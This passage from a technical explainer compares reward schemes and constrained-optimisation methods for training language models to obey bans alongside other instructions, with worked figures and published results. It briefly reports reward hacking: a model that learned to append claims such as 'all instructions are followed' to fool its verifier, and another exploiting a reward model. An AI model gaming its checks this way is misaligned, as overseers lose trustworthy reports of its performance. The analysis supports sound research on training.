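| 90 | 43 | 1.1 | 48 |
| 95 | 66 | 0.02 | 70 |

Larger groups help, but they take much more compute. With 64 responses per prompt, the number used in the original GRPO work, 34 per cent of groups would still contain no success if the model satisfied each constraint 60 per cent of the time. The opposite problem appears late in training. If a model satisfies each constraint 99 per cent of the time, 53 per cent of groups of eight contain only successes, and these provide no signal either.

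If only one reply in a group of eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. A reply that met every constraint except the ban gets the same −0.38 as an empty reply.

Real prompts can be much less favourable than this calculation suggests. Yamashita and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 988 training prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from IFM5, a dataset with one to five constraints per prompt. All 16 responses succeeded for 17.4 per cent of prompts, some but not all succeeded for 17.7 per cent, and none succeeded for the remaining 65 per cent. Given the model's average success rates, only about 10 per cent of prompts would have had no successes if all prompts with the same number of constraints had been equally hard.

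The model evidently succeeds almost always on some prompts and almost never on others. Vasileva similarly found that repeated attempts failed on the same prompts. In about 35 per cent of the groups, all 16 responses satisfied and broke the same constraints, so no formula for combining the checks can separate them. The pass-rate reward gave a signal in 47.7 per cent of groups, far more than 17.7 per cent but still less than half.

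### How the other constraints weaken the ban

The second weakness of the all-pass reward affects prohibitions directly. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a response satisfies constraint $i$, and let constraint $k$ be the ban. If the constraints are independent, the expected reward is the product of all the $q_i$, and its derivative with respect to the ban is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}]}{\partial q_k} = \prod_{i \neq k} q_i$$

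The benefit of obeying the ban more often is therefore proportional to the chance that the response meets every other constraint. If the model meets each of seven other constraints 60 per cent of the time, that chance is $0.6^7$, or 2.8 per cent. It falls from 36 per cent with three constraints in total, including the ban, to 13 per cent with five and 0.4 per cent with twelve. An assistant that often omits the help link or the price earns almost no extra reward in training for avoiding competitors' names.

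Under the pass-rate reward, the same derivative is one-eighth, or 12.5 per cent, however badly the model does on the other rules. If the model earns its pass-rate reward only when it obeys the ban, the derivative is $(1 + 7 \times 0.6)/8$, or 65 per cent.

GRPO narrows the gap because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is small when successes are rare. In very large groups, this raises the incentive to 0.22 for the all-pass reward and 0.72 for the pass-rate reward, so the ratio falls from 4.5 to 3.3. Once the model satisfies each constraint 95 per cent of the time, the incentives are 1.48 and 1.62 respectively. The all-pass reward's weaker incentive is therefore most serious early in training, or when one of the other constraints remains hard to satisfy.

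Dependence between constraints can make the problem worse. The relevant figure is the chance that a reply meets the other seven constraints given that it obeys the ban. If replies that avoid naming competitors tend to be vague and leave out the price, that chance will be lower than it is across all replies.

One compromise is to multiply the checks within smaller sets and average the results, as Peng and colleagues do with two scores. If four code-checked and four judged constraints are each met 60 per cent of the time, a response gets each score 13 per cent of the time. About 11 per cent of groups of eight responses would then contain no reward, compared with 87 per cent when all eight checks are multiplied together. The incentive to obey the ban would be about 11 per cent instead of 2.8.

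### The experiment that favours all-or-nothing

He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the rewards in a large training run on Llama 4 Maverick. Professional annotators wrote the training prompts. A copy of Maverick, fine-tuned on thousands of lists of criteria written by human experts, generated a list for each prompt. A second copy, the verifier, was trained first on about 5,000 prompts with expert judgements, then through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, with rewards for agreeing with the experts. Its agreement with human raters on held-out responses rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723.

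With the all-or-nothing reward, Maverick's average all-pass rate on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent. He et al. then tried the pass-rate reward, which they call fractional, and a hybrid that averaged the two.

| Reward | Complex single requests (%) | Instructions carried over several turns (%) | System prompts (%) | Stated average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
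| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The averages favour the all-or-nothing reward, but two rows look wrong. The hybrid's three scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, which would put it last. The fractional reward appears to lower performance on single requests by 11 points and raise it on longer conversations by 13. Every other row has a higher score for single requests, so those two figures may have been swapped. That would not affect the average, and the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the all-or-nothing reward's 4.5-point lead over the fractional reward. But He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and report no error bars or repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between training runs.

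They offer two explanations. The all-or-nothing reward trains the model to satisfy every criterion, which is also how the benchmark scores it. The fractional reward may also be noisier, because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria.

The second explanation depends on which kind of mistake the verifier makes. If it wrongly fails 5 per cent of satisfied criteria, a perfect response to a prompt with ten criteria would earn the all-or-nothing reward only 60 per cent of the time, while its fractional reward would average 0.95. Wrong failures therefore distort the all-or-nothing reward more. Wrong passes distort it less, because a response that wrongly passes one criterion still earns nothing unless it passes all the others.

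Early in the project, the model learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", and the verifier wrongly gave those responses high scores. He et al. responded by adding two criteria to every prompt, requiring the response to be free of odd material such as long self-evaluation and to be complete.

The first of these criteria is a prohibition, and the all-or-nothing reward enforced it together with the rest. He and colleagues report that the extra criteria solved the problem and that it returned without them. This is encouraging evidence that an all-or-nothing reward can suppress an unwanted output, but it comes from reading examples, and they give no violation rate. The ban also applied to every prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn to follow such a ban only when instructed. The benchmark's complex requests also include negative constraints, but the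 main scores are grouped by type of conversation, so they don't show how often models met those constraints.

This experiment suited the all-or-nothing reward because Maverick already passed about half of the test prompts, so groups with no success were probably less common than in the 60 per cent example. Rufus-Air, which uses the same kind of reward in a full training recipe, also limits its synthetic prompts to between two and six constraints. With a 60 per cent chance of meeting each constraint, a model would meet all of them 36 per cent of the time with two constraints and 5 per cent of the time with six. Rufus-Air's use of the reward doesn't show that it was the best choice, because a recipe changes many things at once.

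### A task with almost no successes

Yamashita and colleagues tested the opposite extreme with the programming exercise FizzBuzz. A program must print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. Their model was a simple table of probabilities that filled in three rules, each pairing a divisor with a word. They checked each program on the 60 inputs from 1 to 60. Only two of the possible programs passed every check, so the researchers could calculate the exact chance of complete success after each update.

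They varied the largest divisor the model could choose and counted how many of five training runs reached a 90 per cent chance of a correct program within 512,000 attempts. The target divisors in these runs were 3 and 5.

| Largest divisor | Chance of a correct program at the start | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 37,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 30 | 1 in 329,000 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
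| 60 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With 60 divisors, the all-pass reward was very likely to fail, because it can't change the model until a run samples a correct program, and each run had about an 83 per cent chance of never sampling one. In the smallest search space, where runs found correct programs early, the all-pass reward was more reliable than the other reward.

The pass-rate reward had a different problem. When the target divisors were 3 and 11, only one input, 33, was a multiple of both. After 153,600 attempts, programs trained on the pass-rate reward passed 98.07 per cent of the checks on average, but had a 0.03 per cent chance of handling 33 correctly.

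Two programs show how this can happen. The first prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and then "Buzz" for multiples of 11. It gets 59 of 60 inputs right and fails only on 33. The second handles 33 correctly and then multiples of 3, but it has no rule for 11, so it gets 56 right. The pass-rate reward favours the first program, even though it needs two changes to be correct and the second needs only one more rule. Partial credit is useful when it leads towards complete success, but here it led the model away from it. A company that watched only the average could miss a ban that its assistant almost always broke, especially if the ban were one of 60 rules.

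### Ranking only the clear improvements

To avoid both problems, Yamashita and colleagues compare responses without giving them a total score. Response $i$ beats response $j$ only if it passes every check that $j$ passes and at least one more. Economists call this Pareto dominance. If each response passes something that the other fails, the method leaves the pair unranked.

Reply A names Orange. Reply B obeys the ban but omits the cancellation period and the help link. Reply C does the same but also omits the price, so B is better than C. A can't be ranked against either, because it breaks the ban but includes items that they omit. The table shows how each method treats the three replies at the start of training. The columns use different scales, so only the signs can be compared across them.

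| Reply | All-pass advantage | Pass-rate advantage | Weight from partial ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: breaks the ban | 0 | +1.22 | 0 |
| B: omits two items | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| C: omits three items | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The weights come from a loss called partial-order likelihood policy optimisation, or POLPO. It gives each response the score that DPO uses, $s_i = \beta \log(\pi(y_i)/\pi_0(y_i))$, and converts the scores into probabilities of complete rankings. The model of rankings picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. The loss adds up the probabilities of every complete ranking $\sigma$ that agrees with the known comparisons:

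$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{\sigma\ \text{consistent}} \;\prod_{n=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{s_{\sigma_n}}}{\sum_{j=n}^{N} e^{s_{\sigma_j}}}$$

Three rankings of the telephone replies place B above C, with A first, second or last. Their probabilities add up to $e^{s_B}/(e^{s_B}+e^{s_C})$, which does not depend on A, so the loss becomes the DPO loss for B against C. Training therefore improves the omissions without teaching the model to name Orange. In the coding experiments, with eight responses per prompt, computing this loss added less than 0.1 per cent to training time.

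On the FizzBuzz task, POLPO reached the target in every run, after 82,000 to 100,000 programs on average. When Yamashita and colleagues kept the loss but ranked only complete successes above failures, training behaved almost exactly as it did with the all-pass reward. The improvement on this task must therefore come from the comparisons between programs that did not fully succeed.

POLPO doesn't treat the ban as more important than any other rule. Training discourages a reply that breaks the ban only when the group also contains a reply that obeys the ban and follows every other rule the first one follows. A developer who cares most about the ban has to express that priority another way, such as by setting a separate limit on violations.

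### What happens as constraints are added

Yamashita and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on IFM5 with each method, using 16 responses per prompt. They repeated each run three times and tested it on 1,983 prompts held out from the same dataset. The table gives the all-pass rate by number of constraints.

| Constraints | Before training (%) | All-pass reward (%) | Pass-rate reward (%) | POLPO (%) |
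|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 45.8 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 26.2 |
| Overall | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |

The all-pass reward does not fall further behind the pass-rate reward as constraints are added, as it should if rare successes were severely limiting it. The gap is 2.9 points with three constraints but less than one point with four or five, and differences of that size are within the variation between runs. One likely reason is that about a quarter of the training prompts had a single constraint, which the model often satisfied from the start. What it learned from those prompts would help it with the same type of constraint in longer lists. A developer can therefore ease the problem by including shorter lists in training.

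POLPO did better than both, and its lead over the all-pass reward grew from 1.4 points with one constraint to between 4 and 9 points with more. Most of the improvement seems to come from the comparison pairs rather than the ranking formula, because training on the same pairs with the ordinary DPO loss gave 61.0 per cent overall, almost the same as POLPO's 61.3. POLPO's model still failed about three in four prompts with five constraints.

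MulDimIF, a second benchmark, groups its prompts by difficulty. At the hardest level, where each prompt has four to eight constraints, the all-pass reward raised complete success from 32.3 to 83.0 per cent. The pass-rate reward raised it to 85.6 per cent and POLPO to 85.7. The all-pass reward can therefore work with as many constraints as the telephone company has. But the training and test prompts in these experiments came from the same collections, so the scores don't show how well the models would follow unfamiliar rules.

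A third experiment supports the calculation about weakened incentives. Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, had to solve mathematics problems while following one to three rules about length, format, wording and the like. It received the all-pass reward only if its answer was also correct. Before training, with reasoning switched off, it answered correctly only 13.8 per cent of the time, so following the rules usually earned no reward.

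After training, the model followed all the rules in 55.7 per cent of responses with the all-pass reward and 76.0 per cent with the pass-rate reward. The gap widened from 7 percentage points with one rule to 19 with two and 34 with three. However, the all-pass model solved more problems (31.4 per cent against 27.1), and the two models had almost equal shares of responses that were both correct and compliant (20.2 and 19.3 per cent).

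With reasoning switched on, the all-pass reward reached 22.6 per cent on this joint measure, against 30.7 for the pass-rate reward and 33.8 for POLPO. The gap in rule-following was about 25 to 31 points at every number of rules and did not grow as rules were added. These runs also appear to rest on a single training seed, but they suggest that one difficult requirement can remove most of the reward for obeying the easy rules, including any bans. The mathematics benchmark includes forbidden words and a ban on commas, but Yamashita and colleagues report no separate results for prohibitions in any experiment.

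The difference from the Meta result is hard to explain. The starting success rate can't fully explain it, because Qwen3-4B passed 57.3 per cent of the MulDimIF prompts before this training, slightly more than Maverick did on AdvancedIF. The pass-rate reward still did marginally better with Qwen3-4B. Model size and verifier type also differed, and the Meta result may partly be chance.

### Rewriting the instruction to fit the response

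*Replay Failures as Successes* uses failed responses in another way, by removing the constraints that they broke. The idea comes from earlier reinforcement learning, in which an agent that misses its goal learns from the attempt as if it had aimed for the place it reached. For language models, the procedure is:

1. Sample six responses to a prompt and check every constraint.
2. Select two failed responses.
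3. For each one, rewrite the prompt without the constraints that the response broke.
4. Give the response a reward of 1 under the shorter prompt, and keep its reward of 0 under the original.
5. Train on the original and rewritten examples together.

Early in training, the selection favours responses the model was uncertain about as it wrote them, then gradually shifts towards those that satisfy the largest share of constraints. The method can also learn from prompts on which every response fails in the same way, because it treats each failed response as a success on a shorter list of constraints.

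Rewriting the prompt suits a ban that applies only when the prompt states it. If reply A names Orange but meets the seven requirements, the rewritten prompt keeps the requirements and drops the ban. The same reply is then rewarded without the ban and unrewarded with it, so only the ban can explain the difference. Ordinary training on the company's prompts never provides that contrast.

The same step would be harmful for outputs that are always wrong. If a reply leaked a stranger's card number, the method would delete the rule against doing so and reward the reply. A developer would have to mark such rules as permanent and discard any response that breaks them. The method could also reward unhelpful replies, since a refusal that satisfies only the ban could earn a full reward once every other constraint is deleted from the prompt. The later preference for responses that satisfy most constraints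 should reduce this risk but doesn't rule it out.

The experiments used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, trained on 16,000 prompts with more than five constraints each. Each model's all-pass rate was measured on seven benchmarks, giving 21 comparisons. The pass-rate reward beat the all-pass reward in 17 of them, and its average lead across all 21 was 0.7 points. Replaying failures beat both rewards in every comparison, with an average lead of about 4 points over the all-pass reward.

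Choosing the failures to replay at random still gave about two-thirds of that gain, so the rewriting matters more than the selection rule. The main results are reported by benchmark and don't show whether the models broke fewer bans. This omission matters because the method rewards forbidden outputs whenever it removes the ban.

### Blaming the right words

All these methods score a response as a whole, so they penalise harmless words along with the forbidden ones. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) aims the penalty at the passage that breaks the rule, such as a mathematical formula in a response that should not contain one.

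The method first trains a separate model to estimate how relevant each token is to each constraint. The training data include responses that break a constraint. Some are compliant responses changed as little as possible to break one, and others were written by a model that wasn't shown one of the constraints. A strong language model then marks the passages responsible for satisfying or breaking each constraint.

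During reinforcement learning, each token's relevance, from 0 to 1, is multiplied by +1 if the response satisfied the constraint or −1 if it broke it. The method standardises these values within the response, so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averages them over the constraints. Half of the result is added to the usual advantage for the whole response:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{response}} + 0.5\,A_{i,t}^{\text{token}}$$

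Suppose reply A has 100 tokens and only "Orange" is relevant to the ban. After standardising, that token's value is about −9.95 and every other token's is +0.10. If the other seven constraints contribute nothing to "Orange", averaging over all eight gives −1.24, and halving that gives −0.62. In a group with reply B, the pass-rate reward gives every token in reply A an advantage of +1. The total for "Orange" is then +0.38, so training would still make it more likely. With the all-pass reward, both replies score zero, so the advantage is zero and the total is −0.62. Token-level credit can therefore supply the signal that the all-pass reward lacks, but at this weight it doesn't always outweigh a misplaced advantage from the pass-rate reward.

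The standardising step can also amplify noise. The paper argues that this step cancels out constraints to which all tokens are equally relevant, but that happens only if the relevance scores are exactly equal. If they vary slightly by chance, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the variation to the size of a real signal. This is likely with bans that a reply complies with, because no particular word makes it compliant. A small constant in the denominator would reduce the problem, but the paper's formula doesn't include one.

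*Rubrics to Tokens* tests versions with both kinds of response-level reward and reports higher all-pass and per-constraint rates than its baselines. Both rates count prohibitions and requirements together. As with unlikelihood training, the penalty identifies only the word to avoid, so the whole-response reward has to steer the model towards a good substitute.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

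Group normalisation can distort partial rewards even when they provide a signal. If seven replies satisfy all eight constraints and one misses only the help link, the seven each get a pass-rate reward of 1 and the other gets 0.875. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the incomplete reply gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had satisfied none of the constraints.

MDP-GRPO keeps the pass-rate reward and tries to correct for awkward reward distributions. Yamashita and colleagues say it changes both how training samples responses and how it estimates their advantages. GDPO instead standardises the results of each check separately before averaging them. This could help with rare violations, because the rarer failure gets the larger penalty without the developer having to choose a weight. If one reply in eight breaks the ban, its standardised score on that check is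 −2.47. If half the replies omit the help link, each of those scores only −0.94 on that check.

That advantage disappears when no reply in the group breaks the ban, because the check then contributes nothing. In Yamashita and colleagues' instruction-following tests, GDPO did about as well as the simple rewards, with all-pass rates of 56.8 per cent on IFM5 and 88.6 per cent on MulDimIF. These combined rates don't show whether the models broke fewer bans.

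## Can a prohibition be a separate limit instead of one term in a total?

A developer can make a prohibition a separate limit by setting a maximum violation rate. Training then maximises the reward for everything else while adjusting the penalty for violations to stay under that rate. But the limit usually applies to an average over all prompts, so a model can meet it and still violate the prohibition often on a few of them. In one experiment, a model's average harm score was well within the limit, yet the judge that produced the scores rated 23 per cent of its responses unsafe.

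### How requirements pay for a violation

In a weighted sum, a reply can make up for a violation by doing well elsewhere. Under the pass-rate reward with a penalty of 0.5, reply A, which meets all seven requirements but names Orange, scores 0.375. A reply D that names no competitor but contains little beyond the customer's name, and so meets only one requirement, would score 0.25. Training would therefore favour reply A. At this penalty, a violation lowers the score as much as five missed requirements.

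A penalty above 0.75 would rank every reply that obeys the ban above every reply that breaks it. It would also rank an empty reply above reply A, so a model could learn to avoid violations by writing almost nothing. The developer has to find a suitable number by trial and error, and no single number suits every prompt. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward that is 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness, which may work well for ordinary questions but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones.

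### A penalty that adjusts itself

The alternative is to fix the acceptable violation rate, $d$, and let training find the penalty. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[1-c_k(y)] \le d$$

The usual way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty of adjustable size. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a compact version with an explicit threshold. With the KL term included, the objective is

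$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}[1-c_k(y)] - d\bigr)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this has the same solution as an ordinary penalty, because $\lambda d$ doesn't depend on the model. But here $\lambda$, the *multiplier*, changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat{v} - d)\bigr)$$

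where $\hat{v}$ is the measured violation rate and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the telephone company sets a limit of 1 per cent, the multiplier is currently 0.10 and $\eta$ is 1. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. The model writes 400 replies, and the verifier finds a competitor's name in 20 of them, a rate of 5 per cent.
2. The rate is 4 percentage points over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.04 to 0.14.
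3. Each reply earns its pass-rate reward, minus 0.14 if it names a competitor. Reply A now scores 0.735, just below the 0.75 of reply B, which obeys the ban but omits two items. At the old multiplier, reply A scored 0.775 and came out ahead.
4. An update makes the better-scoring replies more likely, and the cycle starts again.

If only two of the next 400 replies name a competitor, the multiplier falls by 0.005. Ideally it settles at a value that keeps the violation rate equal to the limit, or at zero if the model stays under the limit without a penalty. The developer doesn't have to work out the right penalty beforehand.

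When the limit is low, the rule can raise the multiplier much faster than it lowers it. A batch with 30 per cent violations raises it by 0.29, and undoing that takes 29 batches with no violations, each of which lowers it by 0.01. If the model is trained with GRPO, the algorithm's rescaling can cancel the effect of a higher multiplier, as it can with a fixed penalty.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined limits of this kind with training on human feedback, which to their knowledge no one had done before. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model scored harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below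 zero.

Dai and colleagues first formulated the limit as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Limiting the average cost is weaker than limiting the violation rate, because a very harmless response can offset a harmful one.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, for three rounds. Human annotators judged 53.08 per cent of its responses harmful before training and 2.45 per cent afterwards. This drop can't be attributed to the adjustable penalty alone, because each round also used new preference data, and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

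In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues compared the method's adjustable penalty with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as judge, fixed penalties of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the adjustable penalty did. This is a little surprising, because a fixed penalty equal to the adjustable penalty's final value has the same ideal solution. The best fixed value may lie between those they tested, or adjusting the penalty during training may itself help.

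The limit also depends on the verifier's accuracy. The cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the next two. If a verifier is wrong about one reply in seven, a measured violation rate of 1 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the true rate.

### Finding the right multiplier

Each change in the multiplier alters the model, which then requires a different multiplier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that such training often fails to converge. One remedy is to calculate the multiplier in advance, using samples from the original model and the formula for the ideal KL-regularised solution, and then train only once. But real training often falls short of that ideal, and a model that ends up over the limit gets no correction.

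Zhang and colleagues' method, CAID, makes that correction. It trains the model with the current multipliers, measures how far the result misses each limit, adjusts them and trains again. If a calculated penalty should have cut violations to 1 per cent but the rate is still 5 per cent, the next run uses a larger penalty. In the paper, each limit is a minimum improvement over the original model on a score such as safety.

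Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure comes close to the best possible solution if some setting of the model's parameters satisfies every limit with room to spare. How close it comes depends on the *parametrisation gap*, which measures how far an arbitrary set of output probabilities can lie from the nearest set the model can produce. They argue that this gap is small for large models, but it may not always be, since Kim and colleagues constructed a constraint for which no efficient model matches the ideal distribution.

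The proof also assumes that each training run finds the best possible model for its multiplier, which developers cannot confirm. So it supports the method's design but doesn't guarantee that a particular trained model is under its limits. In experiments on two datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and safety, Zhang and colleagues report that CAID met its limits better and improved the trade-off with the main reward.

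Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, calculate the penalty from the model's distance to the limit, so they have no multiplier to learn. Let $s_i$ be the margin by which the model satisfies limit $i$, and $m$ the number of limits. The weight on that limit is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{m \cdot \max(s_i,\, \mu^2)}$$

where $\mu$ shrinks as training goes on. With one limit and $\mu$ at 0.1, the weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5, 2 at a margin of 0.05, and 10 once the model breaches the limit. The penalty therefore starts to grow before there is any breach. Engineers call this a logarithmic barrier.

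In the first experiment, Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructional conversations and set limits on the average length of its responses. Without limits, the average was 121.6 tokens. They tried ten ranges, some only 12.5 tokens wide, and the average fell inside the range every time, while the model predicted the training task's text about as well as before. But the telephone company wants *every* reply to have between 60 and 120 words. An average of 90 words doesn't ensure that, since half the replies could have 30 words and the other half 150.

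A second experiment set minimum average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both the barrier and a learned multiplier met the minimums. In the three cases with figures for both methods, the barrier gave a slightly lower loss on the main task (0.814 to 0.820, against 0.822 to 0.825). Dhillon and colleagues found the learned multiplier extremely sensitive to its step size. That sensitivity may be a better reason to prefer the barrier than the small difference in loss. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees convergence for a language model.

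### Doing without a multiplier

CGPO, a method from Xu and colleagues, requires every response to satisfy every constraint and uses no multiplier. Programs and language models judge the responses. A response that fails any judge's check goes into the "violated" group, and the rest go into the "satisfied" group. One version of the update makes high-reward responses in the satisfied group more likely and low-reward responses in the violated group less likely. Another learns only from the satisfied group.

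CGPO is a conjunctive gate followed by a reward model, although it is described in the language of limits. A response must meet every constraint to enter the satisfied group, so replies A and B both go into the violated group. CGPO shares a weakness with the all-pass reward, since the satisfied group is empty when no response meets every constraint. Its advantage over the all-pass reward is that the reward model can still rank the responses when they all pass.

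Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.0 model with 70 billion parameters on five kinds of task, each with its own judges, reward model and settings. This avoids applying the same weights to ordinary and dangerous questions. CGPO beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, by 12.5 per cent on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult questions, and by 2 per cent on IFEval, which tests formatting rules. PPO's coding scores collapsed partway through training, apparently because the model had learned to exploit the reward model, while CGPO's kept improving. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of treating tasks separately, and they don't measure violations of a particular ban.

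A newer method works directly from preference pairs and has no reward model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give each objective its own set of pairs and its own DPO loss. At each step, their method, RACO, does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient of each loss and combines the gradients using weights that the developer has chosen.
2. It looks for a correction that would help the objective doing worst under this combined update.
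3. It caps each objective's share of the correction at its chosen weight, then adds the correction to the update.

The cap prevents the correction from overriding the developer's priorities, but it also makes a firm prohibition harder to enforce. Suppose the ban has a weight of 0.2 and helpfulness has 0.8. If the model is doing badly on the ban and the correction would raise the ban's share to 0.7, the cap cuts that to 0.2. A multiplier would instead keep increasing the ban's weight until the violation rate fell.

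Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it reaches a point where no small change would improve every objective at once. That point is also stationary for the plain weighted sum of the losses. The correction may improve the path training takes, but RACO sets no maximum violation rate, so violations can persist if they improve the other objectives enough. Chen and colleagues report that RACO achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods in tests on summarisation and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

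### What an average can hide

A limit of 1 per cent permits a violation rate of 20 per cent on one prompt in twenty, if the model never breaks the ban on the others. Training doesn't have to go wrong for this to happen, because the ideal solution has much the same pattern. Suppose 5 per cent of the company's prompts ask about rival plans, and the model names a competitor in 90 per cent of its replies to them before training. For all other prompts the rate is 5 per cent. With equal rewards, meeting a 1 per cent average limit takes a multiplier of about $3.7\beta$, which gives these results:

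| Prompts | Before training (%) | With a 1% average limit (%) | λ/β to reach 1% on these prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| About rival plans | 90 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| All others | 5 | 0.13 | 1.7 |

Like a fixed penalty, a single multiplier for all prompts is too weak for the hardest ones. Questions about rivals make up 5% of prompts but lead to almost 90% of violations. If the company can identify these questions in advance, it could set a separate limit for them with its own multiplier.

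When a ban applies only to prompts that state it, a developer should average the violation rate over those prompts alone. If one training prompt in ten contains the ban, a limit of 1 per cent averaged over all prompts permits a 10 per cent violation rate where the ban applies. Safe RLHF's training prompts likewise included some unrelated to safety.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem with average costs "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another +5. Their average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, though the second response is unsafe. They also trained a model that gave unsafe responses to nearly half the prompts even though its average cost was already below the limit. Training it with a limit on average cost made it no safer.

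The RePO method replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. It then aims for an average of zero, which is possible only if every response is safe. No model can average below zero, so the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers, which requires that some model score strictly below the limit, doesn't apply. RePO instead uses a penalty that never decreases and is capped at a fixed maximum.

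The table gives the share of safe responses according to two judges. SACPO, another comparison method, applies DPO to safety and helpfulness in turn.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: cost model (%) | Alpaca-7B: GPT-4 (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: cost model (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| SACPO | 80.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
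| RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, well below zero, yet 23 per cent of its responses were unsafe. RePO reduced that to under 9 per cent, with slightly better helpfulness scores than before training. But RePO was trained on the same cost model that scored it. When GPT-4 rated RePO's responses to a largely different set of prompts, it classified 28 to 31 per cent as unsafe. A limit on every response is evidently a better target than a limit on the average, but RePO was far from meeting it.

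When a verifier checks only whether a ban was broken, the cost $C$ is already either 1 or 0, so $\max(C, 0)$ changes nothing. The target of zero does help, because any positive limit permits some violations, and the model can use them on the hardest prompts.

A model may also meet its limit on the training data only by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest. During training, it adds a margin for uncertainty to the measured cost before comparing it with the limit. It then tests the finished model on the reserved prompts and releases it only if a statistical upper bound on the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

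The method guarantees that the chance of releasing a model over the limit stays below a figure the developer chooses, such as 5 per cent. Chittepu and colleagues tested it on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability. But the guarantee covers only the average cost measured by the cost model. A model that violates the prohibition 15 per cent of the time on one prompt in twenty, and never on the rest, has an average violation rate of 0.75 per cent, so with enough test prompts it would pass a 1 per cent limit.

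A limit on *tail risk* addresses this by restricting the worst cases, for example the average violation rate on the worst 5 per cent of prompts. In the rival-plans example, that rate is 17.6 per cent, so the model would fail. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm and not just its mean. Such constraints usually require the model to exceed each level of harm no more often than a reference does. They can catch a small group of very harmful responses that an average would hide, but a ban that is either kept or broken has no levels of harm to compare.

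### Several limits at once

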